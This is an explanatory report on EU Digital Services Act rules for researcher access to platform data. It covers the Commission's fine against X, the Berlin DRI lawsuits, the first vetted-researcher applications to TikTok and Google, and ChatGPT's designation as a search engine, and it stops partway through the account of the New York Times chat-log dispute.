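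### Who can use Article 40(12)

Article 40(12) covers data "publicly accessible" in a very large service's interface, such as posts, like counts and public profiles. The service must provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Researchers apply to the company for this data and to national regulators for non-public data.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must be able to keep the data secure and protect personal data. They must also explain why the data and period they request are necessary and proportionate. They may use the data only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU.

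Researchers seeking public data do not have to belong to a university or promise to publish their results, as applicants for non-public data must. Article 40(12) expressly includes researchers at non-profit organisations, and the Commission says a platform may not reject someone merely for having no affiliation. A campaign group such as AlgorithmWatch or a freelance reporter can therefore qualify, but a commercial auditing firm would probably fail the independence test. The looser requirements make sense because anyone can already read the data.

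### How X treated applicants

According to Marsh and Seiling (2026) in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, €40 million of the fine was for restricting researchers' access to public data. The rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and a defective archive of advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes what happened to researchers after X's duty to give them access took effect on 28 August 2023.

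For the first ten weeks, X had no process for researchers to apply for data access. They could pay about $100 a month for 10,000 posts, too few for most studies, or $5,000 a month for up to a million. They could also write to a general email address, but X had never advertised it for this purpose.

In November 2023 X introduced an application form and offered successful applicants the $5,000 plan for free. It approved nobody until late January 2024, and by May it had accepted only 4.7% of applications. Marsh and Seiling note that X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply, but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. In its standard rejection email, X suggested that applicants look at its paid plans.

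In about half of the rejections, 123 of 243, X said that the applicant would not use the data "solely" for research on systemic risks in the EU. X interpreted "solely" to mean that every use of the data had to serve that purpose directly and exclusively. Marsh and Seiling give the example of a researcher who collects posts about elections around the world to learn how foreign actors might target European ones. X would have objected to the posts about elections elsewhere. The European Commission held that researchers must use the data only for research that contributes to understanding risks in the EU, but that the research may also cover other places.

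X also rejected two applicants because their organisations were outside the EU, although Article 40(12) does not require organisations to be based there. The Commission objected to X's limit of a million posts a month as well. Twitter's free programme for academics, which X closed in 2023, had allowed ten million.

### The privacy defence

X argued that the law was unclear and that it had interpreted it cautiously to protect users. Its main privacy arguments, and the European Commission's answers, were these:

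| X's argument | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Public posts can reveal sensitive information when someone analyses them in bulk or after the author has deleted them | Studies of systemic risk often need such patterns, so a platform should first look for a safer form of access |
| A supposed researcher could pass the data to a hostile government or a business | Both could already buy data in the same detail from X |
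| Without guidance on how the DSA fits with the GDPR, a strict approach was prudent | Twitter had served thousands of researchers, which showed that access and data protection were compatible |
| Sending data outside the EU creates risks | X must follow the GDPR's rules on transfers, but it never raised this concern when it rejected the two applicants, and it sells data to customers outside the EU |
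| Platforms should anonymise data or replace names with codes, whereas scraping collects it raw | The DSA's preamble makes an exception where this would make the research impossible |

X's own records also undermined its defence. Only a small share of its rejections mentioned privacy or security, and its standard rejection emails had no wording for such concerns, so privacy was probably not why X rejected most applicants.

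The argument about paying customers shows that X was inconsistent, but not that the data was harmless, since a company can also be careless about the data it sells. Someone who deletes a post has the same interest in having it gone whether a university or an advertising firm holds the copy. The Commission still allows X to protect such people by refusing an application if it can point to a specific risk to personal data. Marsh and Seiling expect platforms to use this ground more often now that the Commission has rejected the other grounds.

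### Whether researchers may scrape despite a platform's terms

X's terms ban scraping without its written consent. The European Commission decided that X may not enforce this ban against researchers who meet the conditions of Article 40(12) of the DSA. On the Commission's reading, platforms must give these researchers public data and must not stop them from collecting it themselves. The DSA's preamble says that providers "should not prevent" such researchers from using public data.

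The Commission added that some research is impossible unless researchers collect data independently, because X's research interface cannot show how the recommendation system responds to a particular user.

X replied that Article 40(12) creates a controlled form of access and never mentions scraping. X pointed out that the EU wrote an explicit exception into copyright law when it wanted to allow automated copying for text and data mining. X also relied on *Ryanair v PR Aviation*, a 2015 judgment about whether an airline could restrict scraping by contract, and on its right to property and freedom to conduct a business. It warned that scrapers overload servers and invade privacy, citing Clearview, a company that scraped large amounts of social media data for commercial purposes.

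X's point about the wording is serious, because in EU law a preamble can help to interpret an article but cannot add a duty to it. The Commission has the stronger argument about purpose. If researchers may use only the data a platform provides, the platform controls the evidence against it. Researchers need a second source to check that data, as the errors in Facebook's academic data showed. An exception for researchers would not help Clearview, which would not qualify under Article 40(12).

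X said it would consider requests for permission to scrape and had received none. The Commission answered that X had not described any way to apply, and that making qualified researchers wait for permission was itself an undue delay. But X is still allowed to use technical checks to find and stop scrapers who do not qualify, and it could block a qualified team by mistake. Marsh and Seiling expect that the team would then have to prove its eligibility, so it might still need X's approval to continue.

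The Commission's reading protects researchers from a claim that they broke X's contract, but they must still comply with the GDPR. It is less clear whether X must tolerate test accounts with invented identities, which its terms ban separately.

### X's action plan and its challenge in court

On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the problems with researcher access and the advertising archive. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X will process applications faster, provide data for free and change its terms so that they no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient in June, mainly because of its audit arrangements, and the Commission clarified several points in response. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry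 out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X has promised "appropriate volumes" of data without defining them. X has also not promised to stop blocking researchers' scrapers by technical means. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, suspects X may have made its promises mainly to avoid daily penalties. Samuel cites a tracker of applications in which X had given no researcher direct access. Researchers choose whether to report to the tracker, so it may overstate the problem, but X's own acceptance rate was also very low.

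X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Brandstätter and Crofts (2026), in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*, report that the court registered three cases on 16 February, one brought by Musk, one by X.AI Holdings, and one by two other X companies together. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the eight grounds in the X.AI case, none of which mentions privacy. In several, the company disputes that it is responsible for X, and others concern the Commission's procedure and the size of the fine. In the seventh, it argues that the Commission read duties into Article 40(12) that the article does not contain.

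On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join two of the cases, those of Musk and the two other X companies, in support of annulment, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). A Commission spokesperson responded the next day that the Commission was "ready to defend our position in court", according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of researchers, has also asked to take part. The cases still appear to be pending. They do not in themselves suspend the decision, so X has to carry out its plan in the meantime. If X wins on the seventh ground, it could reinstate the scraping ban.

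### Two election studies in the Berlin courts

The Commission took more than two years to issue its decision, which is too slow for anyone studying an election. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit in Berlin, therefore sued X directly with the help of GFF, a German civil rights group that brings test cases.

In the first case, DRI wanted data such as the reach, likes and shares of posts around Germany's election on 23 February 2025. It sued on 4 February, and Euronews (2025) reported that the Berlin Regional Court ruled in its favour within 72 hours. X then objected that the judge had worked for GFF, and the judge left the case, according to Brussels Signal's *German judge taken off controversial DSA case against X* (2025).

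The court lifted the order in May, after the election, and X did not have to hand over anything. According to heise online's *Data access for researchers*, the court accepted that it had jurisdiction and that DRI could rely on the DSA, but held that the case was not urgent enough for an interim order. DRI had waited too long before suing. German courts typically expect applicants for such orders to act within one or two months, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026) by Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, who work for DRI and GFF.

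DRI moved faster in its second case against X. On 5 November 2025 it asked X for six months of data to look for coordinated fake accounts and foreign manipulation around Hungary's election in April 2026. X refused on 12 December, and DRI sued five days later. A different judge at the same court decided that German courts had no jurisdiction, but on 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher regional court reversed that decision and ordered X to provide the data until 30 June, with no quota.

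The dispute over jurisdiction mattered because claimants in the EU normally have to sue defendants where they are based. X is based in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. An exception lets claimants sue where a wrongful act causes harm. The judgment, published in English by GFF (2026), treats the refusal of data as such an act and locates the harm in Berlin, where DRI planned to do the research. The GDPR lets people sue at home, but the DSA has no such rule of its own. Holznagel (2025), a judge at the higher court, had suggested after the first order that legislators might add one.

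X also argued that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was "an activist organisation with political objectives". The court answered that the DSA does not limit the term to individuals, and that civil society organisations can do research even if they have political aims. This reading is less strict than the EDPB's draft test for scientific research under the GDPR, which covers qualifications and independence. A group could therefore gain access under the DSA and still have to show that it qualifies for the GDPR's research concessions.

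Privacy played a small part in the case. X said DRI's data protection measures were inadequate but, according to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, did not specify what was wrong with them. The court found the request proportionate because DRI had explained how it would protect personal data. It also noted that the data was already public.

The order came less than eight weeks before the Hungarian vote. It covered posts from 1 January onwards, so DRI could still request posts made before the order, but not those that had since disappeared. The Commission's decision notes that evidence of disinformation is often deleted within weeks. The article by Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, published on 6 March, does not say whether X had supplied any data by then. DRI's lawsuits produced no data for the German election, but the order for the Hungarian one came early enough to be useful if X complied promptly.

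Other researchers cannot be sure of the same result. German courts do not have to follow the ruling, and the Berlin court did not refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice because the case was urgent. In an October 2026 update, Peers writes that EU case law has not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA.

### The findings on Meta and TikTok

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. It said their procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Preliminary findings are formal accusations that a company can contest before any fine. The company can also offer binding commitments, as the online marketplace AliExpress had done in a case that partly concerned researcher access. Neither the Meta case nor the TikTok case appears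 to have reached a final decision.

Unlike X in 2023, Meta and TikTok had working research interfaces, so the complaint against them is more about the data researchers receive. Bekavac and Palmieri describe gaps in access that remain after a company approves a researcher's application. New posts can take up to four days to appear in the interfaces, so Instagram Stories, which vanish after 24 hours, never reach researchers. Meta allows 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts could use them all. Much of the missing information is about the platform's own decisions, such as whether it labelled a post as AI-generated or reduced its reach.

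TikTok did raise privacy, saying that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in direct tension with the GDPR, and asked regulators to explain how to comply with both. Its argument is better than X's if it concerns names, small accounts or deleted posts, where a researcher's copy can expose someone who wanted less attention. But it is a poor reason to withhold a label showing that TikTok had restricted a widely viewed video. Bekavac and Palmieri propose treating everything a platform recommends to users as public and protecting people through conditions on access. TikTok would then have to supply the video's data and label, but could require researchers to keep them in a secure environment.

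## First applications for platforms' internal data under EU law

Unlike the data at issue in the Commission's fine against X, the data covered by Article 40(4) of the DSA is not public. It includes records of what each user saw, the results of internal experiments and logs of moderation decisions. Researchers cannot scrape this data, and volunteers can donate only their own small part of it. The procedure for requesting access opened in late October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 but do not appear to have approved any by mid-September.

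### From application to access

The regulator in the country where a platform has its EU base, not the platform itself, decides who gets the data. It must follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). For TikTok, X, Google and Meta, this is Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. Researchers elsewhere in the EU can apply through their own national regulator, which only makes a first assessment and forwards the file.

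Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises the seven conditions that applicants must meet:

1. They belong to a research organisation.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They disclose who funds the research.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal data.
5. They need the data for the period requested, and the request is proportionate.
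6. The research will help people understand systemic risks in the EU and assess the measures against them.
7. They will publish the results free of charge.

If the data is available elsewhere, applicants must explain why that source is not good enough. A team that wants public TikTok posts might have to show that TikTok's research interface is unreliable.

The regulator has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a binding "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the start and end dates of access, and the method of access. The platform may have to send the data to the researchers or put it in a secure processing environment, a closed system where they can analyse records without taking copies away. The operator of such a system must give each researcher a separate login, keep access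 logs and provide enough computing power for the project.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. Commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. Users' privacy is not a separate ground, because the regulator has already considered it when choosing the method of access.

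The regulator has another 15 days to rule on the changes. A platform that disagrees can request and pay for mediation, which may last up to 40 working days. The regulator does not have to take part, and its decision stands if the talks fail. In *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, van de Kerkhof (2025) calculates that the whole process can take 150 working days, or about seven months. That total excludes any extensions and the 25 working days the parties may spend requesting and arranging mediation. A platform can also go to court. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, warns that platforms may have only a short time to appeal against a request.

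Once access begins, the platform must supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data. It may not add its own rules on storage or deletion, such as the 30-day refresh rule for TikTok's research interface. Vetted researchers can therefore keep posts that users later take down, unless the regulator requires the researchers to delete them.

Access ends on the date in the request. The regulator can end it earlier if the researchers no longer meet the conditions.

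### Who is responsible for personal data

Responsibility under the GDPR changes as the data moves from the platform to the researchers:

| Stage | Controller | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the application | The regulators, for the applicants' own details | Use only the details the procedure needs |
| Providing the data | The platform | Share what the request specifies, in the way it specifies |
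| Analysing the data | Normally the researchers' institution | Have a legal basis, assess the risks and maintain the promised safeguards |
| Sending personal data outside the EU | Whoever sends it | Put a valid transfer mechanism in place, such as approved contract clauses |

The European Commission does not name a controller for the research itself, but its regulation requires researchers to identify their own legal basis, which is a controller's duty. That basis can be legitimate interests or a task in the public interest, and researchers also need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR to process any sensitive data.

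The platform's legal basis for sharing the data is simpler. A reasoned request legally obliges the platform to share, and Article 6 of the GDPR recognises a legal obligation as a basis for processing. The delegated regulation also provides the exception needed to share sensitive data. The platform therefore cannot easily argue, as Facebook did to Social Science One, that privacy law forbids sharing.

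Approval does not guarantee that the research complies with the GDPR. The regulator that approves the project is usually not a data protection authority. It may consult one, but that authority can still investigate the researchers afterwards. Coimisiún na Meán therefore recommends a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how to reduce them, even where the GDPR does not clearly require one.

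### Why Ireland rejected the TikTok application

Two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied for internal platform data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi) describes what happened to the application.

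The team asked for public posts that were hard to obtain through TikTok's research interface. It also wanted non-public data, including records of how people reshared videos outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and internal guidelines for enforcing the platform's rules. It filed the application with the Dutch regulator. Coimisiún na Meán refused it on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed on five of the seven points:

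| What was missing | Type of problem | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vetted-researcher status | Paperwork | Employment documents in English or Irish |
| Enough detail on commercial independence | Status | A fuller declaration |
| Proof of adequate security and confidentiality | Data security | Evidence of specific safeguards for this data |
| Justification for the data and time frames | Data protection | A reason for each type of data and each period |
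| An explanation of what the team would publish, given data protection concerns | Data protection | A plan for reporting results without exposing users |

The first two failures are little evidence of any danger to TikTok's users. The researchers worked full time at universities but had submitted documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept, which Goanta and Iamnitchi call an oversight on their part. A request for translations could have solved this.

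The other three failures concerned real risks. Reported content can include false accusations and intimate images, and records of resharing may reveal who sent a political video to whom. A regulator should ask why researchers need such records, how long they will keep them and what they will publish. The internal guidelines posed a much smaller privacy risk because they presumably contained little or no personal data. The team might have done better to request them in a separate application, so that doubts about the user data did not delay access to the guidelines.

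By elimination, the application seems to have met the requirements on funding and connection to systemic risk, and the regulator apparently had no objection to the topic.

The team was unusually well prepared. Two of its members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on the new procedure, and its data management plans followed standards they had used in successful grant applications. But the Irish regulator's detailed guidance came too late to help the team. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported its publication on 20 February, the day after the refusal.

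Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for applying too early and treating a legal procedure like a grant application. They had expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch regulator gave only a non-binding opinion, and Irish law governed the decision. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. This is sensible, but few researchers can easily assemble such a team.

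### AlgorithmWatch's request for Google data

AlgorithmWatch, which had closed its Instagram study in 2021, applied in the same week as the TikTok team. It wanted to investigate AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. If people read the summary without visiting the websites behind it, publishers lose the traffic that funds their reporting. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* also describes factual errors, including summaries from September 2025 that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor months after he had left office.

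The organisation asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the overview. Google had said it had assessed the tool's risks, but Oliver Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, called the details "mysterious" in the organisation's press release. With internal data, researchers could check that assessment.

AlgorithmWatch's request for Google data seems to pose far less risk to users than the TikTok request. Individual search histories are sensitive because people search for illnesses, debts and divorce lawyers. But total searches and clicks, broken down by country, month and type of website, could answer AlgorithmWatch's question, and they would not identify anyone if Google left out very small groups.

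AlgorithmWatch sent its request to the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, but Ireland makes the final decision on Google Search. By late January 2026, the German regulator had received nine applications for internal data from researchers, according to its *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 7. Sitzung des Beirates* (2026). It had forwarded one to Ireland, and applicants had withdrawn six because they could use the easier route for public data. In June, the regulator's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026) reported that it had forwarded three. Ireland had refused one of these, and the other two were still open. The TikTok team had applied through the Netherlands, so this was a separate refusal. The regulator did not name the applicants, so it is unclear whether AlgorithmWatch's request was among the three.

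The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) gives an EU-wide total of 49 applications by 19 May. The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave a talk on the procedure on 16 September. Notes on the talk by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, record that regulators had not approved any applications.

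An article published that September nevertheless describes AlgorithmWatch as already using its access. The regulators' published figures do not support this, and AlgorithmWatch may have been using public data, which it has a separate right to access. No vetted researcher is confirmed to have received internal data from any platform, so it is too early to judge how well platforms will comply.

Other researchers have studied AI Overviews without waiting for the procedure. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used a web crawler to examine when the summaries appear and how faithful they are to their sources. A crawler can record what Google displays, but not whether people then click on a link. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, describes a study by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen that found a 40% fall in clicks to publishers, with no measurable improvement in how users rated their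 searches. Google's own records could show whether the fall was similar across EU countries and types of publisher.

Google would struggle to claim that it has no such records. On 1 December 2026, Southern reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* that website owners can see their clicks and click-through rates from the summaries. Each owner sees only their own site's figures, but publishers could pool them, as Uber's drivers pooled their records. Publishers who joined might not be typical, so this would not replace AlgorithmWatch's request, but it could reveal a large error in Google's figures.

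### Which institutions can meet the requirements

Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers between March and May 2025, before the procedure opened. Respondents passed the survey on to colleagues, so the sample is not representative, and the regulator treats the results as indicative. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 82% of respondents worked at universities or other academic institutions and 12% at non-governmental organisations. They reported access to the following support:

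| Support | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Technical specialists | 85% |
| Ethics committee | 85% |
| Data protection officer or similar | 79% |
| Legal or contract services | 74% |
| Data protection training | 63% |
| Secure processing environment | 39% |

Most respondents could therefore get advice, but most could not offer a secure place to analyse sensitive records. They could still use a system run by the platform or another provider, but a platform-run system would make them dependent on the company they were investigating. The survey does not report separate figures for universities and small organisations. Since most respondents were academics, the figures probably overstate the support available to a typical campaign group.

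Money was the most common obstacle, named by 58% of respondents. Only 16% had full funding for their planned applications, and another 20% said their funding was still in progress or depended on getting the data. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes the problem as circular, because funders want to know that a team will have the data, but the team needs money to prepare the application. This particularly disadvantages young researchers and poorer institutions.

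The requirements may help explain why researchers applied less often than they had expected. Respondents to the Coimisiún na Meán survey planned to file 448 applications in the first six months, about nine times as many as regulators across the EU had received after nearly seven months. The six German withdrawals indicate that some applicants found public data was enough. Other researchers may be waiting for the first approval before they spend months on an application.

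### Why reporters and small groups may be shut out

Unlike research on public data, Article 40(4) requires every applicant to be affiliated with a research organisation as defined in EU copyright law. This broadly means a non-profit or public-interest body whose main aim is research, or education that includes research. The DSA's preamble allows this to include civil society organisations that conduct scientific research to support a public-interest mission. AlgorithmWatch has a reasonable case under that wording, but a commercial newspaper does not qualify because its main activity is journalism, and neither does a freelance reporter with no affiliation.

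A reporter could work with a university without being employed there, because the European Commission accepts other forms of legal association. But a reporter without such a link would have to rely on the academics' published results. The newspaper would also have to wait months for data about an election, and public interest might have faded by then. The GDPR's journalism exemption would not help, because it does not entitle a newsroom to a platform's records.

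Small research groups may be eligible but lack the staff to apply. They need a separate application for each service, so a study of the same rumour on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube would require three. According to Bruns's notes on the talk, Weller also mentioned international information-security standards that applicants must follow. A group of five people might have to build a compliant system for a single project, while a university can spread the cost over many.

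The affiliation rule, which excludes people without an institution, has a privacy justification. If a freelancer loses a laptop containing records of what 100,000 people watched, those people are unlikely to be compensated, and a regulator has only one person to hold responsible. A university can discipline its staff, pay damages and maintain security after a project ends. But the rule also excludes a reporter who wants only totals or a change log for a moderation system, and the privacy justification does not apply to that request.

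### How the undefined word "data" narrows requests

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", although both adopt the GDPR's definition of personal data. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examines ten company submissions on the draft regulation and the data catalogues that platforms later had to publish. Amazon and Booking.com argued that "data" should mean only raw quantitative data sets. X objected to giving researchers raw data. Meta said that platforms should not have to create data they did not already have, for example by building new logging systems.

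Meta's point is reasonable up to a limit. Article 40(4) gives access to existing data, and a company should not have to record more about its users just because a researcher wants it. But a platform could use the same argument to refuse a simple calculation from records it already holds. If Google logs each search and each click, it can count the searches without a click without collecting any new data.

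The delegated regulation's examples of data are much broader than the companies' definitions. They include individual users' exposure to content, data used to personalise recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and information on moderation systems. These examples should help a team that asks for records of changes to a ranking system. However, they appear in the preamble, so a platform might still argue that they do not settle what "data" means. Van de Kerkhof considers it unclear whether researchers can obtain internal policy documents or information that a platform infers about its users.

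The catalogues should help researchers find out what data exists. Platforms need not list everything, and researchers may request data that is missing from the catalogue, but it is difficult to describe unknown data precisely enough to show why they need it. A catalogue limited to existing interfaces does little to help them find the data those interfaces leave out. Annabell found that Google and Meta mainly linked to existing data sets and interfaces, while the fashion retailer Zalando listed tests of new features and moderation documents.

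If a platform says the requested data does not exist, the regulator must check whether the claim is justified and whether the problem is temporary. Van de Kerkhof notes that neither the regulator nor the researcher has much opportunity to verify the claim. Regulators can consult independent experts, and should when a platform denies having data that it appears to use in its own products. Uber's drivers avoided this difficulty by requesting everything the company held about them, but Article 40(4) requires researchers to justify what they ask for.

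### Vetting and data that leaves the EU

The strongest reason for vetting is that internal data can reveal things people never chose to publish. A record of every video someone watched could suggest an illness, their sexual orientation or a change in their political views, and people cannot opt out of a study they don't know about. In the Coimisiún na Meán survey, 53% of respondents expected to request individual records with names replaced by codes, and 34% expected to request data that directly identified people.

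Kogan's use of Facebook data shows why the conditions on commercial interests and security matter more than a university affiliation. Kogan was working under a commercial contract, so an honest application from him would have failed the independence test. A secure environment would also have made it much harder to remove the files.

Transfers abroad are harder to control. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers anywhere in the world can apply if their work concerns risks in the EU. About 27% of respondents to the Irish survey were based outside the EU. Excluding everyone abroad would lose valuable research, since an American or Indian expert may be the best person to study a problem in Europe. But a foreign government might pressure a university to hand over the data, and the university's contract with the platform does not bind that government.

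The draft delegated regulation required regulators to consult data protection authorities, but the final version only allows them to. Van de Kerkhof acknowledges that mandatory consultation could have caused delays, because those authorities are already overburdened, but considers the change risky when data leaves the EU. A secure environment inside the EU would help, since researchers abroad could run their analysis without holding a copy of the data. They might still see individual records, so the strictest version would return only totals, as Amsterdam did when it ran reporters' tests on its welfare model.

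The regulation sensibly lets regulators match the method of access to the sensitivity of the data. But a team that wants anonymous click totals must meet the same affiliation rule as one that wants viewing histories. Regulators could still ask the first team for much less evidence on security and decide its application sooner. They could also consult a data protection authority whenever identifiable records would leave the EU, which would add delay only where the risk is greatest.

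## ChatGPT under EU researcher-access rules and the dispute over its chat logs

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed the chatbot under the act's strictest rules, so researchers should be able to apply for its data from January 2027. How much they will get is uncertain, because nearly everything ChatGPT writes is private to one user. The best evidence of how outsiders might examine these conversations is an American copyright case in which a court made OpenAI give newspapers access to 20 million of them.

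### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can answer prompts by searching the web.

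OpenAI reported 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the companies' methods, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán will decide on applications for internal data. The new duties begin four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. Pinsent Masons dates their start to January 2027, and PPC Land to the end of December.

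### Chats that do not search the web

The designation clearly covers ChatGPT's answers drawn from websites, such as a reply about which parties are standing in an election, but it may not cover replies from the model alone, such as a response to someone describing a panic attack. The chat function does not necessarily search the web. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's European audience.

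OpenAI could argue that a search engine designation should cover only the ChatGPT replies that use web search. A reply written without a search does not fit the definition of a search engine, and the Commission has limited designations before, as when it designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messaging. But the comparison is weak, because Snapchat keeps private messages separate from public content, whereas one ChatGPT conversation can mix replies that use the web with replies that do not.

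Researchers can point to Article 34 of the DSA, which requires designated companies to assess risks from their services and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system. That reading makes more sense for risks to mental well-being, since a harmful reply does the same damage whether or not it cites a website. Neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question.

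### What researchers could request

No researcher has yet used Article 40 on ChatGPT, so the routes in this table are the likely ones:

| Data | Route | Is it personal data? | What it could help answer | Contested point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material anyone can open, such as conversations shared through a public link | Article 40(12) | Often, because users write about themselves and others | Which answers about an election people pass on | Whether replies to a researcher's own prompts also count |
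| Records of the websites ChatGPT retrieved, ranked and cited | Article 40(4) | Not if totalled by website, but yes if attached to a user's prompt | Whether it favours large publishers over local ones | Whether the ranking records are trade secrets |
| Results of safety tests on released versions | Article 40(4) | Rarely | Whether OpenAI knew of a fault and whether its fix worked | Whether test reports are "data" |
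| Total use by country, month and topic | Article 40(4) | Not if the groups are large | How many people ask about voting before an election | Whether OpenAI must calculate totals it does not already keep |
| Conversation logs | Article 40(4) | Yes, and often special-category data | How ChatGPT answers people in crisis | Whether chats without a web search are covered |

Citation records would make a good first request. They concern the search function and bear on media pluralism, one of the risks the act names. Researchers can already question ChatGPT and note the websites it cites, but they cannot see which pages it retrieved and left out, or how often users clicked the links. Totals for each website would provide much of this information without exposing anyone's questions.

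OpenAI would struggle to argue that it cannot count conversations by topic. In a December court filing, OpenAI (2025) describes its own research on a million de-identified ChatGPT messages, which the research team analysed without reading them. Outside researchers could ask for the same kind of analysis, broken down by EU country.

Researchers will not need to apply for access to advertising data. ChatGPT began showing ads in Europe in August 2026, and OpenAI must now publish an archive of each ad's content, advertiser, targeting and reach.

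### Why "publicly accessible data" covers so little

Researchers can collect public posts from X, but ChatGPT has no similar public collection of replies. It writes a new reply to each prompt and shows it to one person. The wording can change when someone else asks the same question, and it may depend on what the user said earlier. Article 40(12) is the easier route for campaign groups and reporters, but for ChatGPT it may give them little beyond conversations that users have shared.

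Researchers could argue that ChatGPT's replies to their prompts are public because anyone can obtain a reply. If a regulator agreed, the Commission's decision on X might also stop OpenAI from using its terms of service to block eligible researchers who send prompts automatically. OpenAI could answer that a reply is not existing data because ChatGPT generates it only when someone sends a prompt.

Winning this argument would help with some studies. For example, a team could ask ChatGPT 500 questions about an election every day and count the errors. But the team would not learn what real users ask or how ChatGPT replies after three hours of conversation.

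### What the access rights leave out

The Commission designated a service, not the AI models behind it. The DSA does not mention model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. An applicant could argue that weights count as data, but OpenAI would have strong objections based on security and trade secrets. Few questions about ChatGPT's effects in Europe require access to the weights.

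Access to training data is more debatable. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that a model's design, including its training data, affects the quality of the information users receive. This could justify asking which news sites OpenAI used and how much text came from each, but hardly a request for the whole collection, which contains huge amounts of copyrighted and personal material.

The researcher-access rules do not appear to cover unreleased models, because nobody in the EU is using them yet. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that OpenAI must assess risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Researchers, however, have no right to test the feature at that stage. Outside evaluators who examine unreleased models do so by agreement with the developer.

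The research must also concern a risk on the DSA's list. Dangerous medical advice fits under public health, and help with making a weapon could fit under public security. It would be much harder to justify a study of whether ChatGPT is replacing translators, or whether a model would deceive its own developers. OpenAI has separate duties under the EU's AI Act, as Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes, but that act gives researchers no equivalent of Article 40.

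### How publishers obtained 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles for users.

OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations in compressed form. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million, then agreed to 20 million, which they chose from a list that showed little more than dates. OpenAI began to decompress and de-identify these conversations that August.

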